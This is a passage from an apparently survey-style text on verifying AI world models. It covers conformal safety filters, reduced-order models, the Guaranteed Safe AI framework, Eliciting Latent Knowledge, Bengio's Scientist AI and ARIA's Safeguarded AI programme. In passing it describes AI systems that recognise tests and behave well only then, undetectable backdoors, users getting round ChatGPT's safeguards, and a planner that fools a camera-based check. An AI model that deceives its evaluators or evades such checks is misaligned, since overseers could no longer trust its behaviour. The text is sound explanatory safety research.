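The separate encoder kept the block and let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter. Only 7% of its runs ended in a collision, compared with nearly half without a filter. These results come from one maze and one world model. The overlap also depends on how finely the cells divide the data. Doubling the number of latent cells lowered the overlap to about 0.85 for the ordinary world model and 0.37 for the separate encoder, so it is better for comparing latent states than as an absolute measure of caution.

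### When conditions change

Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and leave extending the bound to a planner's proposed actions for future work. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, regards this kind of gap as the main weakness of learned world models. Conformal guarantees depend on future conditions resembling the calibration data, so they are weakest in the new and extreme situations where they matter most for a power grid or chemical plant.

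Ghosh argues that engineers had world models with better guarantees decades ago, in the form of reduced-order models, which replace a slow physical simulation with a model that tracks only a few numbers. One method for building them, proper orthogonal decomposition, finds a few patterns whose weighted sums reproduce most of the variation in a set of measurements. In the early 2010s, one such model summarised about 100 temperature readings in a data centre with ten numbers or fewer. It predicted the effect of new cooling settings and helped choose them.

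Before each prediction, the data-centre model also produced a bound on its error, based on how far the new conditions were from the measured ones. The bound was a few percent for conditions between those already measured and about 10% outside them. Beyond some tens of seconds, the method flagged its predictions as unreliable. Ghosh proposes this as the standard for critical systems, where a model should either predict within a certified tolerance or report that it can't.

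The older models achieved this in favourable circumstances. Their representations were linear, which works for slowly mixing air but fails for many strongly nonlinear processes. Engineers had to measure some of the constants in each building, so these bounds also relied on data from particular conditions. Ghosh acknowledges these limits. The paper is a position paper with no new experiments and some unfinished references. Its most practical suggestion is to combine the two traditions by using a learned model to generate possible actions and a reduced-order model to rule out any that can't be certified.

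None of the guarantees described here covers deliberate attacks, which are a harder version of the same problem. A conformal bound describes how often large errors occur when conditions vary by chance, but an attacker chooses the conditions. Someone who could tamper with a robot's camera view or training recordings might cause errors much larger than any in the calibration data, perhaps while the latent state still looked familiar. Ghosh cites tests in which leading world models became much less accurate when something as minor as the agent's colour changed.

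### Models that come with an error estimate

Another approach is to train the world model from the start so that its error can be measured and checked, and some of the theory needed for this exists. According to Mootz and colleagues, a 2025 result shows that a safety certificate for the latent model carries over to the real system if the certificate keeps a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. A later result adds a second margin for states that share a latent vector but differ in safety. Both margins must be computed from the true state, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have.

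Measuring the model's prediction error would let us turn a proof about the model into a bound on the robot's real probability of failure. Suppose that, after every history, the model's probability for any set of next latent states is within $\varepsilon$ of the real probability. Then the probability of reaching a failure state within $T$ steps differs between the model and reality by at most $T\varepsilon$. If a proof shows that a robot fails with probability at most 1% over 50 steps in the model, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the real probability is at most 6%.

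The requirement "after every history" is difficult to meet. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points out that current estimates of this abstraction error are conservative and often assume fixed data or full exploration. An agent that keeps learning visits different states as its behaviour changes, so an estimate based on its old behaviour may not apply to its new behaviour.

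Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds that a rarely used shortcut would be faster. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes certificates that the agent updates as it collects data, with separate error estimates for different parts of the environment. A verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and could reject the new plan or send the robot to collect more data under safer conditions.

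In this design, the error estimate would address the first verification question, and a model checker, a program that proves properties of a formal model, would address the second. The policy would act on the verified model's latent states, so its behaviour would depend on that representation. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal has a similar aim for AI systems in general.

Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiments. The agenda also covers changes in the environment, such as a blocked corridor. A language model would write a new world model as a short program, much as in WorldCoder, and repair it using counterexamples from a model checker. A proof that a route is safe would still apply only to that program, so it would not account for the forklifts if the program left them out.

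## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Delgrange's delivery robot would follow only plans that a model checker had proved safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a similar approach for AI in general, including systems more intelligent than people. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper presents a framework and a research agenda but reports no experiments.

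### World model, specification and verifier

The framework adds three parts to an AI system. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check. An output reaches the world only if the verifier approves it.

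The world model is necessary because most safety rules concern outcomes. A program can enforce "never print the word poison" by reading the output, but enforcing "never cause a poisoning" requires predicting what people will do with that output.

Unlike M or MuZero's model, this world model belongs to the checker, and the AI may have a different model or none. The third verification question, whether the behaviour comes from the model, matters much less here because the guarantee covers the AI's behaviour whatever its cause. The verifier answers the second question, whether the behaviour is acceptable according to the model. The guarantee then depends on the first question, whether the model matches the world.

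Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function

$$m: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. Earlier definitions returned a single distribution, but a set can also represent Knightian uncertainty, in which even the odds are unknown. The specification $\varphi(\pi, m)$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy $\pi$ in a model $m$, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier computes a range for that number, and the system qualifies if the range is within agreed limits.

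### A certificate for the corridor

In the three-square corridor with a staircase on square 3, a robot carries parcels between squares 1 and 2, so its policy is R on square 1 and L on square 2. The floor at square 2 is slippery, and engineers know only that L sends the robot down the stairs with a probability $p$ of at most 0.001.

| Part | In the corridor |
|---|---|
| World model | R leads from 1 to 2. L leads from 2 to 1 with probability $1-p$ and to 3 with probability $p$, for any $p$ between 0 and 0.001 |
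| Specification | Starting from square 1, the robot falls within 100 moves with a probability of at most 5% |
| Verifier | A program that checks the proof below |

Let $F_j$ be the probability of a fall when the robot still has $j$ moves to make from square 2. With no such moves left, $F_0 = 0$. Otherwise the next one either causes a fall or leaves $j-1$ to go:

$$F_j = p + (1-p)F_{j-1} \le 0.001 + F_{j-1}$$

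Therefore, $F_j \le 0.001j$. In 100 moves the robot leaves square 2 at most 50 times, so the probability of a fall is at most 5%, and the specification holds for every allowed value of $p$.

The certificate is the formula $0.001j$. The verifier confirms that it starts at zero and rises by at least 0.001 with each move from square 2. In a realistic system, finding such a formula may be very hard, but checking one is much easier.

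The verifier can also reject a safe robot. For 102 moves, the formula gives 5.1%, so this certificate fails even though the true worst case is 4.97%. The whole proof also depends on the figure of 0.001, which the engineers had to supply.

### Six grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. Most of the examples in the table don't come from their paper.

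| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the training data and the system's design | A language model that only continues text |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | M, or Dreamer's model |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from science | Bengio's proposal, described below |
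| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The corridor model above, after an audit |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | None yet for a whole robot and its surroundings |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that a sorting method works |

An abstraction is sound if it allows for everything that could happen, even though it leaves out detail. A model of the corridor could ignore the colour of the floor, but it would be unsound if it omitted the slip. Even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough to answer some questions, such as whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws.

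The scale does not classify every model cleanly. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5, but Level 5 by definition has no world model, and few hand-written models come with a proof from physics. They also expect real systems to mix levels, with rigorous models of sensors and weaker models of people.

Programs that language models write, as in WorldCoder, could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes making such programs predict accurately as the main difficulty.

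### Eleven grades of verifier

The scale for verifiers begins with ordinary testing and ends with proofs that people can read.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that results are comparable |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random content |
| 4 | Generates new inputs in response to the system's outputs, to make it fail |
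| 5 | Does the same using the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | Combines this coverage with a search guided by internal states |
| 8 | Also gives a bound on how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Does so with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

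Balogh and Jelasity's chess adversary, which chose each move to provoke an illegal reply, belongs around Level 4 or 5. The corridor certificate reaches Level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no person could read.

Writing such proofs takes a lot of expert labour, even for simple software. The proposal suggests that AI could do most of this work without much risk, if the AI interacts only with a theorem prover and learns little about the world beyond mathematics and computer science.

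### Why the model should be separate and open to audit

A regulator could dispute the figure of 0.001 in the corridor without understanding the robot's neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues want regulators to be able to challenge AI systems' risk estimates in the same way. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state the assumptions behind their risk estimates, and regulators can challenge those assumptions. Parties who don't trust each other could also check the same certificate, much as states verify compliance with nuclear treaties.

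A separate model may also be simpler than the policy. The rules of chess are much shorter than any program that plays chess well. Balogh and Jelasity could identify every illegal move their networks made because they had the rules in a separate program.

A verifier can't use a language model's implicit world model as it stands. It needs a function it can call on states that the specification can name, whereas a language model takes a history as input. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying that a chatbot follows this rule would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network.

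Probes don't yet provide a world model that a verifier could use. Feng and colleagues decoded statements from a language model, but the model's answers could contradict those statements, so a proof about the statements would not have covered the answers. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues' method found the correct next intersection for only about three quarters of the streets. A verifier would also need the correct intersections for the rest, or a bound on the harm that errors there could do. A language model prompted to predict outcomes is an explicit simulator, but it is a black box and so only reaches Level 1.

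### What testing can and can't rule out

Developers mostly check advanced AI by testing it and by having people try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that these methods can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could plant a backdoor that is computationally infeasible to find without knowing the trigger. Worse, a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

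"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" concedes that extensive testing can support a numerical estimate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, the paper says, its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. That estimate is generous, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. A 95% upper limit would be about three failures per million miles. Either estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

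Defenders of testing can reply that a proof's guarantee can also fail when conditions change. The engineers in the corridor example presumably estimated the chance of a slip from measurements, and a wet floor would invalidate that estimate just as aggressive drivers would invalidate the mileage estimate. Tests also run the real system with its real sensors, so they can reveal hazards that nobody thought to include in a model.

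Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This helps with assumptions people know they are making, but less with things they forgot to include, such as the forklifts. In practice the methods have to be used together, since someone has to test the world model. The paper recommends a portfolio that includes both.

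Dalrymple and colleagues consider interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, useful but too weak on its own for high assurance. Its defenders can reply that a guarantee about outcomes doesn't explain why a system behaves as it does, and that knowing why could help people anticipate failures that the world model doesn't cover. The paper does accept one approach based on interpretability, in which researchers would extract a readable policy from a network and prove properties of it directly, without a separate world model. This would be attractive where the world is hard to model but the policy is simple. Work on the Sokoban networks suggests that even a small policy can require a lot of effort.

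### Is the world too complicated to model?

One answer from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a policy provably satisfies a specification for $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The policy then satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

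With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A guarantee over many steps therefore requires an extremely accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving systems for a limited time, after which they must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

Proponents of the proposal also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. A theorem by Richens and colleagues supports part of this argument, since it shows that a competent agent must contain a predictive model. But people might not be able to read that model, and a verifier needs one they can audit. The verifier's task also differs from an attacker's, because it has to bound the harm from every plan it approves, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

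People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing what a person might do without assigning probabilities. The proof must then cover every action on the list. This avoids relying on probabilities the modeller doesn't know, but it can make the verifier very conservative. If a person in the corridor might always step in front of the robot, the verifier may never approve a move.

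A proof can also fail because of physical details below the level its model describes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the system to compare the model's predictions with observations while it runs, and to hand control to a simpler backup when they don't match. The backup needs guarantees too, because switching the system off isn't always safe, for example when it is driving a car on a motorway.

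### Writing down what counts as harm

Specifications for narrow systems already exist. Engineers can prove that a drone stays within a region, and Dalrymple and colleagues think it is feasible to build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens next.

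An appendix offers a starting point for defining harm. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. What counts as harm therefore depends heavily on the default. A robot that delivers medicine late has harmed the patient if the default is delivery on time, but not if the default is no delivery.

Specifying a simpler measure in place of harm is risky because a planner may satisfy the measure while still causing harm. Learning the specification from human choices also has problems, because different preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. A very cautious specification might avoid these errors but permit almost nothing useful. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help by finding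 cases where two proposed specifications give different results.

That reply is partly fair, but a proof makes the gap more dangerous in one respect, because people may trust a system more once it has a certificate. The framework looks most useful for machines with a narrow job, where people can agree on a short list of unacceptable outcomes. It is much less suited to a general adviser that changes what people believe, since nobody has a formal rule that separates persuasion from manipulation.

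### The diamond in the vault

A world model can predict everything correctly and still be useless to a verifier. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A planner searches for actions whose forecast pictures look good to people, which normally means the diamond is still in place.

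If the search is wide enough, it may find actions that end with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly predicts what the camera will show, so this isn't model exploitation, and making the predictor more accurate would not help.

The predictor's latent state probably contains information about the theft, because the theft affects what the camera shows. So developers might train a second network, the reporter, to read the latent state and answer whether the diamond is still there. They can supply correct answers only for cases that people are able to judge. Two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well:

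- One translates the predictor's information about the diamond.
- The other predicts what a person looking at the pictures would say.

The reporters disagree when the camera is misleading, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to train the first kind of reporter but find a possible counterexample to each.

The specification is about the diamond, but the readable part of the model is about pictures. A verifier could therefore prove that the camera will almost certainly show a diamond, and the proof could be correct both in the model and in reality, without establishing that the diamond is there. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that specifications may need to refer to things nobody observes directly. They suggest, among other things, writing the specification in logic and letting neural networks supply the meaning of terms such as "diamond present".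 A network that learns this from labelled pictures could make the same mistake as the second reporter. Nakamura and colleagues' robot filter also used a failure classifier trained on labelled images, although people could see the spills in their experiments.

An audited model at Level 3 avoids part of the problem because people choose its variables, including the location of the diamond. They still have to establish how the camera's pictures relate to that location.

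### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's approach tries to learn a world model without relying on a single explanation of the data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a 2024 version in which a neural network estimates $P(T \mid D)$, the probability of each theory $T$ given the data $D$, and samples theories according to these probabilities. The theories can be causal models.

This matters most in unfamiliar situations, where many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong. For example, a system might assign 90% probability to theories in which the warehouse shortcut is empty, and 10% to theories in which forklifts use it and hit the robot one time in five. If the system kept only the most probable theory, it would predict no collisions. Averaging over all the theories gives a 2% risk of collision, so a safety limit of 1% would block the plan.

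Exact calculation is usually infeasible, but larger networks and more training should bring the estimate closer to the true probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest favouring theories that survive translation into ordinary language and back. If the theories were in words, people could write a specification that refers to the diamond and the thief they describe. But the method can't assign a risk to forklifts if none of its candidate theories includes them.

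Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop this approach under the name Scientist AI. The system would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. His 2025 account of the design is a research plan, so it doesn't show that the estimates would be accurate enough for this.

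### ARIA changes course

Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). His successor, Ammann, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

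Nine teams began work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them, one working on AI systems for business processes and the other on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in the power grid. World models are hardest to write for physical and social settings like these.

In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would drop a plan to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills. The money went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the physical applications. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk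 AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

Cybersecurity has been the first priority since May 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks it. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites further proposals on a rolling basis but does not yet name the winners of the first call.

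ARIA justifies the change by citing urgency and faster feedback, but the change also makes the world model easier to write. For a program that translates code from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to describe only the allowed inputs and what an attacker can do. Success with software would therefore be good evidence about verifiers but much weaker evidence about modelling power grids or people.

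The results so far are consistent with that account. In the physical applications, ARIA reports that one team interviewed more than 80 people working in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, but it doesn't report a safety guarantee for a deployed system. In software, Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter.

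AI is also starting to speed up the proofs. *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a UA.News article relaying an Ars Technica report, describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's protocol. The agents found no new flaws in the parts they checked, and correctly identified known flaws in older versions. The project did not cover the whole app, it benefited from Signal's earlier verification work, and people still contributed and reviewed at key stages.
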